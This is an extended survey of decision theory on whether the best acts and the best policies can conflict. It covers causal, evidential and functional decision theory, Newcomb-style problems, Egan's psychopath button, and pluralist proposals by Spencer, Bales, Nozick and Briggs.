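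William MacAskill applies the idea to decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he calls a theory *direct* about something if it evaluates that thing by its own consequences, and *indirect* if it evaluates the thing by its conformity to something else. Hooker's rule consequentialism is direct about rules and indirect about acts. Gauthier's theory is direct about dispositions and indirect about acts, which is why Gauthier has to call it rational to leave the $1,000. What MacAskill calls global expected utility theory is direct about everything. The right act is the act that maximises expected utility, the right disposition is the disposition that maximises expected utility, and whether one is right does not depend on whether the other is. The version that calculates expected utility causally is global CDT.

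His example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is also the structure of the meetings in Gauthier's story. Each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under global CDT, defecting is the right act (as long as the player doesn't value what the other would do with the money). But the right sort of person to be may still be one who cooperates, because she will face many such dilemmas, because her record affects whether she gets the chance to cooperate, or because others can tell what she is like. In Gauthier's story, constrained maximisers did better than straightforward ones when people could read each other well enough. In that case the constrained disposition is the right one to have, even though a person who has it gives up a larger gain each time she cooperates.

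People sometimes call this "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks the phrase is misleading, because no single thing is both rational and irrational. The act is irrational, but it comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

### When one evaluates the disposition

In the transparent Newcomb problem, global CDT favours the act of taking both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more. It is less clear which disposition global CDT favours, because MacAskill's definition leaves the time of evaluation open.

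Before the prediction, being disposed to leave the small box when the large one is full causes the predictor to fill the large one. Combined with the best response to an empty box, this disposition is worth $979,010 more than being disposed always to take both. Once the agent sees that the large box is full, her disposition can no longer affect its contents. If she will never meet another predictor, the disposition will now only cost her $1,000, so the right disposition for her from then on is to take both. If she may face the same problem once more, with a fresh prediction, the disposition to leave the small box is worth more when the chance of that exceeds about one in a thousand ($1,000 divided by $979,010). This assumes that she can't take the money now and change her disposition afterwards.

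So global CDT gives an agent who faces her last predictor the same answer whether she asks about her act or her present disposition. It gives the opposite answer only when she asks which disposition it would have been right to have *earlier*. The difference between acts and dispositions is therefore not enough to explain the conflict, and a split theorist also has to appeal to a difference in time.

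There are also cases in which global CDT never favours the disposition to leave the small box. In one, the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, as Meacham supposed for the original problem. People who would leave the small box may still nearly always find the large one full, but their disposition doesn't cause this. MacAskill hopes that global CDT can give us everything that attracts people to FDT, but in this case it doesn't. A split theorist who minds this could apply EDT globally instead, since judging acts and dispositions separately doesn't require her to judge either of them causally.

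### Whether dispositions need a verdict of their own

Ord claims that global consequentialism is simpler than act consequentialism, can express more, and has some of the benefits of rule consequentialism without its drawbacks. But the blog post *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009) quotes a list of the view's supposed advantages and finds none that is distinctive to it. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) thinks the view can answer the standard objections to act consequentialism, but is unsure whether it improves on simply stressing that we can ask how good the consequences of anything are.

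Thornley argues that act consequentialists can say nearly everything that global consequentialists say if they change the verb. Where a global consequentialist says that Sarah ought to *have* compassionate motives, an act consequentialist can say that she ought to *develop* them, since developing motives is an act. Ord had noticed a difficulty with this, which is that motives take time to change. While Sarah is preparing to kill, a global consequentialist can still say that she ought to have compassionate motives, but this would be the wrong moment to start developing them, because she would fail to save the five patients and would stay ruthless for some time anyway.

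Thornley answers that Sarah's act is evidence about her other acts. If people become ruthless by acting ruthlessly, and ruthless people tend to keep acting that way, then the killing makes it more likely that she has acted wrongly before and will again. We can then explain our hesitation to approve of her without claiming that motives are right or wrong in themselves. If her motives had no connection with her other acts, we would have much less reason to hesitate. Thornley adds that the global consequentialist's advice gives an agent no more guidance, since an agent can follow an instruction to have certain motives only by developing them.

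His argument carries over to the full boxes, with the good and bad acts swapped. An agent who leaves the $1,000 acts wrongly according to CDT. But her mistake is evidence that she earlier made herself into someone who would leave it, which caused the predictor to give her a million dollars. A causal decision theorist can therefore be reluctant to criticise her while still assessing only acts. If Thornley is right, global CDT is best understood as ordinary CDT applied to more occasions, including those on which people shape their own characters. That makes the split view more modest and easier to defend, because the causal theorist needs no second set of verdicts to explain why it can pay to be someone who leaves the small box.

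A split theorist could also judge acts and dispositions by different kinds of standard. McElwee argues in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that consequentialism is plausible only as a theory of how we ought to act, and that other evaluative questions need other kinds of answer. As Thornley notes, one might hold that whether a motive is right depends partly on whether it is a fitting response to its object. Someone who applied this view to dispositions could say that the disposition to leave the $1,000 is profitable but not rational. She would then deny the first of Gauthier's two claims as well as the second.

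### What makes a choice rational and how to make it

A second defence of the split view depends on the difference between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a choice rational, and a decision procedure, which is a method for reaching one. MacAskill compares this with chess. The winner is whoever checkmates the opponent, but anyone who wants to win should follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. A criterion may even be impossible to follow deliberately. An odd but coherent example is that an act is right only if the agent didn't think about whether it was right. People who try to apply this criterion will violate it.

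"Causal decision theory" (CDT) can name a criterion or a procedure. Let R_CDT be the criterion that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the most value of all the available acts. Let P_CDT be the procedure of always choosing acts that satisfy R_CDT. A person can accept R_CDT and still refuse to build a machine that runs P_CDT, and some people who favour CDT say they hold this position.

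Suppose an engineer is building a machine to face the transparent boxes for her, and the predictor will examine the finished machine. A machine that follows the best policy will earn her far more on average than one that runs P_CDT. Building a machine is an act, and her choice of design will causally affect the prediction, so by R_CDT she ought to build the one that follows the best policy. When the machine later sees a full box and leaves the $1,000, its choice is irrational by R_CDT, even though she was rational to build it.

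A rival criterion, R_UDT, says that an act is rational only if the agent would choose it by the procedure that would yield the most expected value if she followed it all her life. By this criterion, both the engineer's choice and the machine's are rational. Engineers who disagree about the criterion can therefore build the same machine.

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are usually asking which procedure is best to run, and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. If so, FDT doesn't compete with CDT and EDT, which philosophers propose as criteria for judging acts directly. He also doubts that the best procedure would look like any of the three. People couldn't do the calculations at every moment, so they usually do better with rough heuristics. The best procedure also depends on what the world is like. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, parents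 would want their children to follow a different theory.

In a reply below the post, Abram Demski, who had discussed a draft with MacAskill, accepts that FDT is vague about some of this. He describes "FDT" as an umbrella term for a family of theories and calls the vagueness partly deliberate. But other defenders say they do want a criterion of rightness. They explain that the theory is called "functional" because it is about which outputs an agent should produce, whatever steps she goes through to produce them. On this reading, FDT competes with CDT, and the distinction between criteria and procedures can't settle which is correct. The distinction still limits what counts as evidence. A defender of R_UDT can't establish it merely by showing that machines that follow UDT do well, because someone who accepts R_CDT may agree, and may want to build one. MacAskill's own case against FDT as a criterion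 relies on examples such as Bomb, in which a follower of FDT burns to death to save $100.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a similar diagnosis in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a partial transcript of a conversation with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduce the conversation in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* as an outtake too confused for the main recording, but the diagnosis is clear enough.

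Christiano separates the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists from the dispute over whether to update on what one observes before choosing. He thinks the second is largely semantic, a disagreement about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". He expects it to disappear once people ask what to build into a machine, because causal decision theorists would not recommend building one that follows causal decision theory. He thinks much the same is true of people, and that most causal decision theorists would agree that they should stop doing the right thing if they had the power to.

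In his own life, Christiano tries to weigh both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that he would make it. For example, revealing a secret might do some good, but people wouldn't have told him the secret if they had known he would reveal it. Someone who accepts R_CDT could adopt this as a sensible habit, while someone who accepts R_UDT could take it as a rough account of what makes a choice rational.

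He also mentions a disagreement that would be about facts. The hitchhiker deciding at the cash machine whether to pay may really be there, or she may exist only in the mind of a driver imagining what she would do. If she takes the second possibility seriously, she has a reason to pay that doesn't depend on how she uses the word "rational".

The agreement about machines is weaker evidence for Christiano's diagnosis than it appears, because it concerns an engineer who chooses before the prediction is made. If the predictor has already made his forecast and the machine can't affect it, then by R_CDT the engineer should build a machine that takes both boxes, while a follower of UDT may still want one that leaves the small box. The agreement also doesn't cover a hitchhiker who has reached the city without ever settling what kind of person to be, since she isn't designing anything. By R_CDT she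 should keep her $1,000, and by R_UDT she should hand it over. This dispute seems to be about more than words, because following R_UDT costs her $1,000.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

The proposal to distinguish "decision theory" from "commitment theory" goes further by keeping nearly all of FDT's practical advice while dropping its claims about rationality. It begins with a blackmailer who threatens to publish something embarrassing unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, and he makes it only if he predicts that she will pay. Everyone agrees that she should bind herself in advance to refuse if she can. She can't foresee every situation like this, so she might make one general commitment today to always do whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do.

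If the commitment holds, she will behave much as a follower of FDT does. She will pay the driver, but she will think that paying is irrational and that she is lucky that she can't bring herself to refuse. On this account, the elaborate details of UDT and FDT are an attempt to work out exactly what the general commitment covers.

The proposal improves on global CDT in one respect. The agent hears about Nesov's coin only after it has landed, so a list of useful dispositions might not include one for that case, but a general commitment made beforehand would cover it. Whether anyone can make such a commitment is partly a psychological question. People do manage smaller ones, such as deciding at night to get up early and then doing so despite no longer feeling like it.

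Yet commitment theory and FDT disagree about an agent who has never made any commitments. If a stranger asks her for $100 because a coin has landed tails, she should pay according to FDT, but refusing would break no commitment. The theories can also differ over predictions made before a commitment, since a causal theorist has no reason to commit herself to acting as if she could still influence them. The proposal's author replies that in practice nobody has been predicting us that closely, and presents commitment theory as something sceptics of FDT could accept, but thinks FDT's defenders are nearer the truth.

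### Dividing the field

If there are several questions, perhaps each should have its own field. One such proposal distinguishes action theory, policy theory and agent theory by how much of the agent each leaves out.

In action theory, one ignores the internal workings of the decision maker and treats her as walled off from the world. She receives information and acts, and the world responds only to her acts. CDT belongs here, as do most applications of decision theory in economics. In policy theory, one drops the assumption that the world responds only to acts. Facts about how the agent chooses may leak out, as when a predictor examines her or a husband senses that his wife is the kind of person who would lie to him. FDT belongs here. (EDT can belong in either place, depending on how one extends it to sequences of choices.)

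In agent theory, the agent is no longer treated as separate from its environment. It is a physical thing with limited time and memory, and other physical things can damage it. The question is what to build. The answer depends on the materials and the surroundings, and it needn't be intelligent; if a flood is coming, for example, a boat may be the best thing to build.

A sequel to this proposal sets three tests for whether such a theory will be useful, mainly to people who design intelligent machines:

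- **Robust definitions.** The theory's results shouldn't depend on arbitrary details of how one sets it up. The standard mathematical model of a computer passes, because one can vary many of its details without changing what it can compute.
- **Learning from experience.** An agent should be able to fill in whatever the theory leaves unspecified by interacting with the world. Bayesian probability does fairly well on this test, since people who start from different beliefs often converge as evidence comes in.
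- **Gradual improvement.** There should be a version of the theory that one can approach by many small adjustments, since that is how nearly all successful machine learning works.

The sequel ranks action theory highest and credits it with a long list of practical successes. On this assessment, FDT may be correct for the cases it covers, but those cases are rare. It is hard to work out which other systems are logically connected to one's choice, and the connections probably weaken quickly unless the systems are exact copies. Agent theory ranks lowest, because the best program for one computer may not even run on another.

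These tests measure how helpful a theory is to an engineer, and a theory could fail all of them and still be true. The three fields also may not be separate in the way the split view requires. If action theory is a simplified version of policy theory, as Newton's mechanics is of Einstein's, then both answer the same question with different accuracy, and where they disagree we should trust the one that leaves less out. The proposal comes close to this view when it uses agent theory to settle the choice between CDT and EDT. The split view requires that looking for the best act and looking for the best policy remain different tasks, however much detail one includes.

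A defender of UDT can accept that there are several approaches to decision theory but deny that they are separate fields. Decision theory can be a study of good advice, where one takes an agent's beliefs and options as given and tells her what to do. It can be a study of design, where one puts decision procedures into various situations and sees which do well. Or it can be a naturalist's study of agency, where one observes creatures that seem to act for purposes and tries to understand what makes them agents. These correspond roughly to action, policy and agent theory. But if all three study a single subject, a finding from one can count against a conclusion from another. A defender of UDT might argue, for instance, that an agent is a set of choices with a common purpose, and that advice is bad if it sets those choices against each other. A split theorist can't ignore that argument just because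 she has assigned advice and agency to different fields.

A follower of CDT imagines intervening on her act, but she could instead imagine intervening earlier, on her decision or on the character that led to it. In Newcomb's problem the predictor examined her character, so intervening on her character changes the contents of the box, but intervening on the movement of her hand does not. Easwaran, in *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories*, sorts theories by the point at which they intervene. This classification helps explain why their verdicts differ, but to choose between the theories one still has to say which point matters for the question at hand.

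### Guiding, assessing and explaining

José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three uses of decision theory: guiding one's own choices, assessing the choices of others, and explaining and predicting what others do. He argues that no single version of the theory can serve all three. Buchak (2009), in a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds this mostly convincing.

One of his examples is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But given a choice between 400 deaths for certain and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, most prefer the gamble, although the options are the same. To explain these choices, one has to treat the two descriptions as different outcomes, because people respond to them differently, but to assess the choices, one has to treat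 them as the same outcome, because people ought not to respond differently.

The argument that bears most on acts and policies concerns choices over time. Someone who assesses or explains a person's conduct sees her as a single agent with a past and a future. From that point of view, McClennen's resolute choice makes sense, because the hitchhiker who plans to pay and then pays has managed her affairs well. But she can't use resolute choice to decide what to do when she is standing at the cash machine. If she now has a preference about how much weight to give her earlier plan, she is acting on a present preference and isn't really being resolute. If she has no such preference, it is hard to see what could move her to pay.

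This is a problem for a theory meant both to guide the hitchhiker and to judge her whole journey. A resolute chooser could reply that she does have a present preference for carrying out her plans, and that it makes little difference whether one calls this resoluteness. But that reply won't help someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay regardless of her present preferences.

Bermúdez goes further and concludes that decision theory can't serve any of the three purposes, because they depend on each other. He thinks, for instance, that we can criticise someone for violating a theory only if she could have used it to reason. Buchak doubts this. We also assess how someone has set up her problem, including whether she has overlooked an option, and she can't use the theory to deliberate about that. So a theory may be a good standard for judging choices without being much use to the person who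 is choosing. If Buchak is right, her point helps the defender of R_CDT, who proposes a standard for choices and doesn't claim that people will do well by consulting it.

### Which verdict to act on

The agent in front of the two full boxes may have followed all this and still want to know what to do. She can only take the small box or leave it, so if the verdict on acts conflicts with the verdict on policies, it seems that at least one of them is no use to her.

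The most common objection to global consequentialism is similar, and Greaves calls it the inconsistency objection. If Sarah ought to be compassionate and also ought to kill, but a compassionate person wouldn't kill, then she can't do everything she ought to. Greaves thinks global consequentialists can answer the objection.

The split theorist answers that the agent has asked about an act, so she should take both boxes. The verdict on policies is relevant only when she can change her policy, as she could before the predictor examined her. At every moment, the theory ranks only the things she can do then, and it never both requires and forbids the same one. If she trained herself well enough to take only one box, she will now leave the $1,000. That will be a mistake, even though it results from the best decision she could have made earlier.

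This answer is consistent but uncomfortable. The agent did well only because she became someone who would not follow the advice to take both boxes. If she had been ready to follow it, the predictor would probably have known, and she would now see an empty box. The split theorist can say that the advice is still correct, since a standard for judging choices can be right even if people who live by it do worse. But the agent asked for guidance, and the answer she gets is to take both boxes if she still can.

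## The case that even acts need more than one rule

A split theorist who advises the agent to take both full boxes trusts some rule, usually CDT, to evaluate acts. Some philosophers doubt that any one rule deserves this trust. Their doubts come from cases in which CDT or EDT seems to go wrong about a single choice, not from considerations about policies.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published the best known of these cases in 2007. An agent can press a button that will kill every psychopath in the world. She would like there to be no psychopaths, but she would much rather live alongside them than die, and she thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0.

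She starts with a 5% credence (degree of belief) that she is a psychopath. Pressing can't make her one, so under CDT pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, and she should press. But deciding to press would be evidence that she is a psychopath. Suppose it raises her credence to 95%. Pressing is then worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85, and she shouldn't press. If she decides not to, her credence will fall again. At, say, 4%, pressing is worth 6, and she should press after all.

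Her credence that she is a psychopath depends on how likely she thinks she is to press. If it would be 95% after deciding to press and 4% after deciding not to, then her initial 5% means that she gives herself about a 1% chance of pressing. CDT recommends pressing only while she is nearly certain that she won't, because once she puts her chance of pressing above 6.6%, her credence that she is a psychopath passes 10% and CDT favours not pressing.

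In Newcomb's problem, deciding to take both boxes is also bad news, but that doesn't change CDT's recommendation, whereas the bad news in the button case reverses it.

A follower of EDT avoids this trouble because she compares −85 with 0 and leaves the button alone, which is what many people think she should do. But many of the same people think EDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who accepts both criticisms needs either a third rule or a principled way of switching between the first two.

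### Different quantities on different occasions

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, offers a way to switch between rules. Rational monists, in his terms, think every rational act is rational because it maximises the same quantity, such as CDT's expected utility or EDT's. Rational pluralists think a rational act always maximises some quantity, but not always the same one.

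Spencer first argues that no familiar quantity is the right one to maximize in every case. In his example, one of two boxes holds $100. The agent gets whatever is in the box she points to, plus $5 if she points with her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she won't choose, but he can read only the half of her brain that controls her right hand. His predictions are correct 90% of the time if she points with her right hand and 50% if she points with her left. So she can expect $15 if she uses her right hand and $50 if she uses her left. Spencer thinks she should use her left, even though pointing to the same box with her right would pay $5 more wherever the money is.

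Now suppose she can't point to the black box and can choose only which hand to use to point to the white one. Spencer thinks she should use her right, for the same reason that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Taking away options has reversed the ranking of the two that remain. That can't happen if acts are ranked by a quantity that each has regardless of the alternatives, just as a person's height doesn't depend on who else is in the room. The expected utilities that CDT and EDT use are both quantities of this kind. A committed follower of CDT will reject the first verdict and a committed follower of EDT will reject the second, so the argument will persuade only people who share both intuitions.

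Spencer's positive account starts from a simpler case. An agent must take one of three boxes. The middle one holds $9. One of the others holds $10 and the other is empty, but she has no idea which is which. The best choice is the box with $10, but the rational choice is the middle one, which is worth $9 to her against an expected $5 for either of the others. Maximising actual value would be ideal, but she can't be guided by it. Spencer proposes that, in general, an agent should maximise the best quantity that *can* guide her, where one quantity is better than another if she can expect more actual value from maximising it.

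A quantity can guide the agent only if "this act maximises it" could be her reason for the act. She must be in a position to know that the act maximises the quantity, and this must still be so on the supposition that she performs it. When both conditions hold, Spencer says that the act *stably* maximises the quantity. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes stably maximises CDT's expected utility. In the button case, neither option does, because supposing that she will take either one makes the other look better.

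When CDT's quantity can't guide the agent, she needs the next best. Spencer constructs a series of quantities, from CDT's to EDT's, by making the hypotheses in CDT's formula less and less complete, dropping the most recent history first, then earlier history, and finally the laws of nature. The agent assesses whatever a hypothesis leaves open as EDT requires, by treating her act as evidence. The rational act is one that stably maximises the first quantity in the series that any act stably maximises. In the button case, each of CDT's hypotheses settles whether she is a psychopath, and she moves along the series until the hypotheses no longer settle this. Pressing then counts as evidence that she is a psychopath, and not pressing has the higher value whatever she expects to do.

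She doesn't always have to go as far as EDT. Suppose the person hiding the $100 is one of two assistants, who predict her choice of box with 90% and 50% accuracy, whichever hand she uses. The day before, a highly reliable predictor gave the job to the more accurate assistant if he expected her to use her right hand, and otherwise to the other. Pointing with her left hand is still much better news, at about $50 against $15. But she already faces one assistant or the other, and using her right hand is worth $5 more against either. Spencer's series stops at hypotheses that specify which assistant she faces but not where the money is, so she uses her right hand. He admits that his theory would favour her left if the assistants had made their predictions before the predictor chose between them. He isn't sure that this is wrong, but it is hard to see why the order should matter so much.

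An evidential theorist has the more basic complaint that the score of any quantity that depends only on the agent's beliefs and desires equals the *causal* expected utility of the acts that maximise it. It is then unsurprising that Spencer can prove CDT's quantity to be the best of these, or that in his simulation of 15,000 random decision problems the average score fell at each step from CDT to EDT (by 3.6% in all). Spencer replies that no quantity should ever score higher than actual value, and he challenges evidential theorists to find a plausible scoring method that respects this and always ranks EDT's quantity at least as high as CDT's, which he hasn't managed to do.

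Falling back on the best available guide is more persuasive than the details of the series, partly because it also covers people who can't do all the sums. A firefighter has worked out the expected utility of entering a building by each of three doors, but she has lost the card with the results and has no time to start again. She remembers that the middle door scored 9, and that one of the others scored 10 and the other 0. She should take the middle door, even though she knows that it does not maximise expected utility. She can no longer use expected utility as her guide, just as the person choosing among the three boxes could not use actual value.

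### When there may be no fact to find

Spencer thinks there is a fact in each of these cases about which acts are rational. Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, argues that there sometimes isn't. On his view, whether an act is rationally permissible can be indeterminate, just as it can be indeterminate whether a swatch of paint is red. He calls the different ways of making "permissible" precise "sharpenings", and EDT and CDT each correspond to one of them. The student in the first example is determinately required to study, because the two theories agree. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is permissible on CDT's sharpening and impermissible on EDT's. Spencer would say that the agent must take both.

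An agent has to act even when it is indeterminate which options are permissible. Bales (2017) discusses how to choose in such cases in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*. Being permissible on some sharpening isn't enough to make an option fine to choose. The option might tie with its rival for best on one sharpening and be worse on the other, in which case there is no reason to prefer it to the rival.

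One of his proposals excludes options of that kind, along with any that are impermissible on every sharpening. Another is to add up each option's value across the sharpenings and choose the option with the highest total. He illustrates the second with Bertha, who will step into a cabinet in a week. It is indeterminate whether the person who steps out will be her, and she cares only about herself. She can have $1,000 paid to that person, take $100 now, or take $50.01 now and have another $50.01 paid to that person. The totals are $1,000, $200 and $150.03, so on this proposal she should choose the first. Bales leaves it to the reader whether to accept this kind of hedging.

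In Newcomb's problem, the first of these proposals permits the agent to take either one box or two. The second requires her to take one, since that is better by $979,000 on the evidential sharpening and worse by only $1,000 on the causal one. So a pluralist who started by denying that either theory is simply correct may end up with a single formula that combines them.

### A weighted sum

Robert Nozick had already proposed such a formula in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Leaving out a further term for what an act symbolises, it is

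DV(a) = w × EU_EDT(a) + (1 − w) × EU_CDT(a)

The agent chooses the act with the highest "decision value", DV. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much force she gives to evidential considerations. Suppose that *w* is 0.1 and the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time.

| Small box holds | EDT favours one box by | CDT favours two boxes by | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | One box, by $97,900 − $900 = $97,000 |
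| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | Two boxes, by $810,000 − $8,000 = $802,000 |

The switch comes when the small box holds $98,000. This fits a pattern Nozick noticed in people's reactions. EDT requires people to leave $900,000 behind, and CDT requires them to risk the million for an extra dollar, but few people would do either. Nozick explains this by saying that both kinds of reason are legitimate and neither always outweighs the other.

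The rule also handles the button case. With an initial credence of 5%, pressing has a decision value of 0.1 × (−85) + 0.9 × 5 = −4, so the agent does not press. After she decides not to press, her credence drops to 4% and the value of pressing becomes −3.1, so she has no reason to change her mind.

But with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, her initial calculation would favour pressing. The formula doesn't determine which weight is right, and intuitions about money in boxes are too rough to do so. The weighted sum also gives each act a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so Spencer's argument about the white and black boxes applies to it. Nozick's rule is a single rule in that an agent can apply the same formula everywhere, but his reasons for it are pluralist.

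### Future selves as voters

There may be a general reason why every rule seems to run into counterexamples. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, treats decision rules as voting rules, where the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act she might choose. In the button case, the self who has pressed values pressing at −85, and the self who hasn't values it at 6. Both value not pressing at 0. EDT in effect counts only the value each self gives to her own act. CDT averages the values that all the selves give to an act, weighted by how likely the agent thinks she is to become each of them. She thinks she has only about a 1% chance of pressing, so the average for pressing is about 5.

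Briggs argues that an adequate rule must meet two conditions, and proves that no rule can meet both. The first is a Pareto principle, which roughly requires the rule to rank one act above another if every future self prefers it. EDT fails this condition in Newcomb's problem, because the self who took one box and the self who took two both think that taking two would have paid $1,000 more. The second condition, self-sovereignty, gives each self a special say over her own act.

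Spencer rejects both conditions. In his left-hand and right-hand case, every future self would prefer the right hand for whichever box she points to, but he thinks the agent should use her left. He argues against self-sovereignty with a case involving three shells. If a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would choose shell A, A holds $5 and the others are empty. If he foresaw B, B holds $9, C holds $10 and A is empty. If he foresaw C, the $9 and $10 are swapped. Only an agent who chose A would be content with her choice, since one who chose B or C would wish she had chosen the other. Spencer still thinks it would be wrong to choose A unless she is already confident that she will, because she can expect $9 from either B or C.

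If Briggs is right about both conditions, no decision rule is entirely adequate. This doesn't show that we need several rules, because a rule that uses one quantity for some cases and another for the rest still assigns acts to cases, so the proof applies to it too. One imperfect rule may still be better than another. The problem also arises only in unusual cases. In most decisions, as Briggs points out, choosing an act would not change what the agent thinks of her options, so all her future selves would have the same preferences and every plausible rule gives the same answer.

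Kenneth Arrow proved a similar result in voting theory, that no method of turning voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One might draw a similar conclusion about CDT and UDT. We would like a criterion of rightness that never requires an act certain to make things worse and that isn't self-effacing, but no criterion seems to have both features. Perhaps, then, no criterion is perfect, and once we agree that CDT has the first feature and that UDT is better as a general policy, nothing is left to argue about.

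One philosopher sympathetic to CDT replied to this comparison that we don't usually conclude that something doesn't exist just because it can't have all the properties we expected. Someone might think that a politician is incompetent and also that he is skilfully carrying out a secret plan to transform the country. When she notices the tension, she should give up one of these beliefs but keep believing that the politician exists. In the same way, we can keep the idea of a correct criterion and drop the requirement that it not be self-effacing. The philosopher allowed that there might be no correct criterion at all.

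The reply shows that a correct criterion could exist despite Arrow-style results, but it gives us little reason to believe that one does. We have seen the politician on television, but our only evidence about the correct criterion of rightness is our sense of what it ought to be like, and that sense has turned out to be inconsistent. "Rational" might refer to several properties that nearly always occur together.

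### What a monist can say

A monist can try to rescue CDT by insisting that the agent finish deliberating before she acts. James Joyce defends a view of this kind. As the agent leans towards pressing the button, she learns something about herself that she should take into account. Her opinions settle when she gives herself a 6.6% chance of pressing, at which point pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. CDT is then stable, but it permits her to press. Joyce thinks that is acceptable, but people who find it obvious that she shouldn't press will disagree.

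Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's cases compelling and looks for a new rule that stays close to CDT. He compares each act with a benchmark, which in Spencer's formulation is the average value of all the options in the same state of the world:

B(a) = Σ P(K | a) × (U(a, K) − average of U over all options in K)

A rule that scores each act against the average gets two cases right. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always $500 above the average and taking one is always $500 below it, so the agent takes both. In the button case, pressing scores −42.5 and not pressing scores −3, so she doesn't press. But the rule goes wrong with the three shells, where A scores 3.33 and the others score 2.67 each. The agent takes A and gets $5, even if she expected to take one of the others and get $9.

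A monist could revise the rule after each new counterexample. Spencer concedes that, if there is always a fact about which acts are rational, some single quantity must fit all the facts, since one could assign 1 to every rational act and 0 to every other. Counterexamples can therefore refute particular monist theories but not monism itself. He objects instead that a quantity built to fit the facts wouldn't explain why maximising it makes an act rational.

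I think the monist's best answer is to accept this demand for an explanation and give Spencer's own, which is that in every case the agent should maximise the best quantity that can guide her. This one principle explains why she relies on different quantities when she faces the button, stands before Newcomb's boxes, or races to a fire without her card. Spencer can insist that what makes each act rational is the particular quantity it maximises. The monist doesn't need to deny this, as long as the choice of quantity isn't arbitrary.

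This answer doesn't work against Bales, who could say that even "best" can be made precise in more than one way. But neither kind of pluralism helps the agent who can see that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT agree that she should take both, and so does any weighted sum of them. Taking both is also stable, so Spencer has no reason to move on to another quantity. Every rule for acts that these philosophers allow therefore conflicts with the best policy here.

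## Whether the best acts and the best policy can be made to agree

In most of life, the best acts don't conflict with the best policy as they do in the case of the two full boxes. This is because the best acts together provably make up the best policy if an agent's situation meets a few conditions.

### Conditions for agreement

The main condition is that the world responds only to what the agent does. Nobody reads her policy, and no hidden factor shapes both her acts and her surroundings. She must also remember everything she has done and seen. Finally, she must update by conditioning, which means that when she observes something, she drops the possibilities it rules out and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Her preferences are assumed to stay the same throughout. (Abram Demski adds conditions about how well calibrated her beliefs are to the problem.)

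Suppose a prospector thinks there is a 50% chance of oil under a field. Drilling costs 40, and the oil would be worth 100. For 5, she can buy a test that will tell her for certain whether the oil is there. She can work backwards from her last choice. After a positive test, drilling is worth 60. After a negative one, she should not drill, which is worth 0. Buying the test is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 25, and drilling without it is worth only 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, so she buys it. If she had compared the expected values of all her policies at the start, she would also have chosen to buy the test and drill only if it was positive.

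To see why this works in general, let *h* be a complete record of what the agent has done and seen before her last choice. The ex ante value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × EU(π(h), given h)

The chance of reaching *h* depends on luck and on her earlier acts, but not on what she would do at *h*. Since she forgets nothing, she can choose separately for each record, so π(h) appears in only one term of the sum. She therefore maximises the sum by choosing the best act at each *h*. Once she knows what those last choices are worth, she can work out the earlier choices in the same way, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this backward induction.

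Conversely, a policy that is best ex ante prescribes a best act in every situation she has some chance of reaching under it. It may prescribe anything in situations she has no chance of reaching. For example, "Never enter a casino, but if you are in one, bet the house" is as good ex ante as a more sensible policy, provided she will never enter one.

The prospector's example shows what the other conditions do. If she still believed there was a 50% chance of oil after a negative test, she would drill, contrary to the best policy. If she forgot the result, she would have to make the same choice after a positive test as after a negative one, so she could no longer consider the two cases separately.

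When a predictor reads the agent's policy, as in the transparent problem, P(h | π) depends on that policy, so she can't treat it as a constant. In the coin-toss game she can, but her choice on tails also affects the term for heads, so she can't maximise each term separately.

### Acts and policies as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study what happens without the main condition. They consider an agent who alternates between acting and observing in a world whose hidden state can influence both what she sees and what she does. The contents of Newcomb's large box are an example of such a hidden state, because the predictor's knowledge of the agent links them to her choice.

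They find that EDT can be extended to such problems in two ways. An agent can treat only her next act as evidence about the hidden state, or she can treat her entire future policy as evidence. CDT has only one extension. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the next act, *e* the observation that follows, and u(e) the utility it brings. The values of following π are

Action version of EDT: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

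Policy version of EDT: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π from then on) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

CDT: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

In each case, V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after *e*. A policy version of CDT that intervened on all the agent's future acts at once would give the same formula. An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it, and the next observation comes before those later acts, so intervening on them doesn't change the observation's probability.

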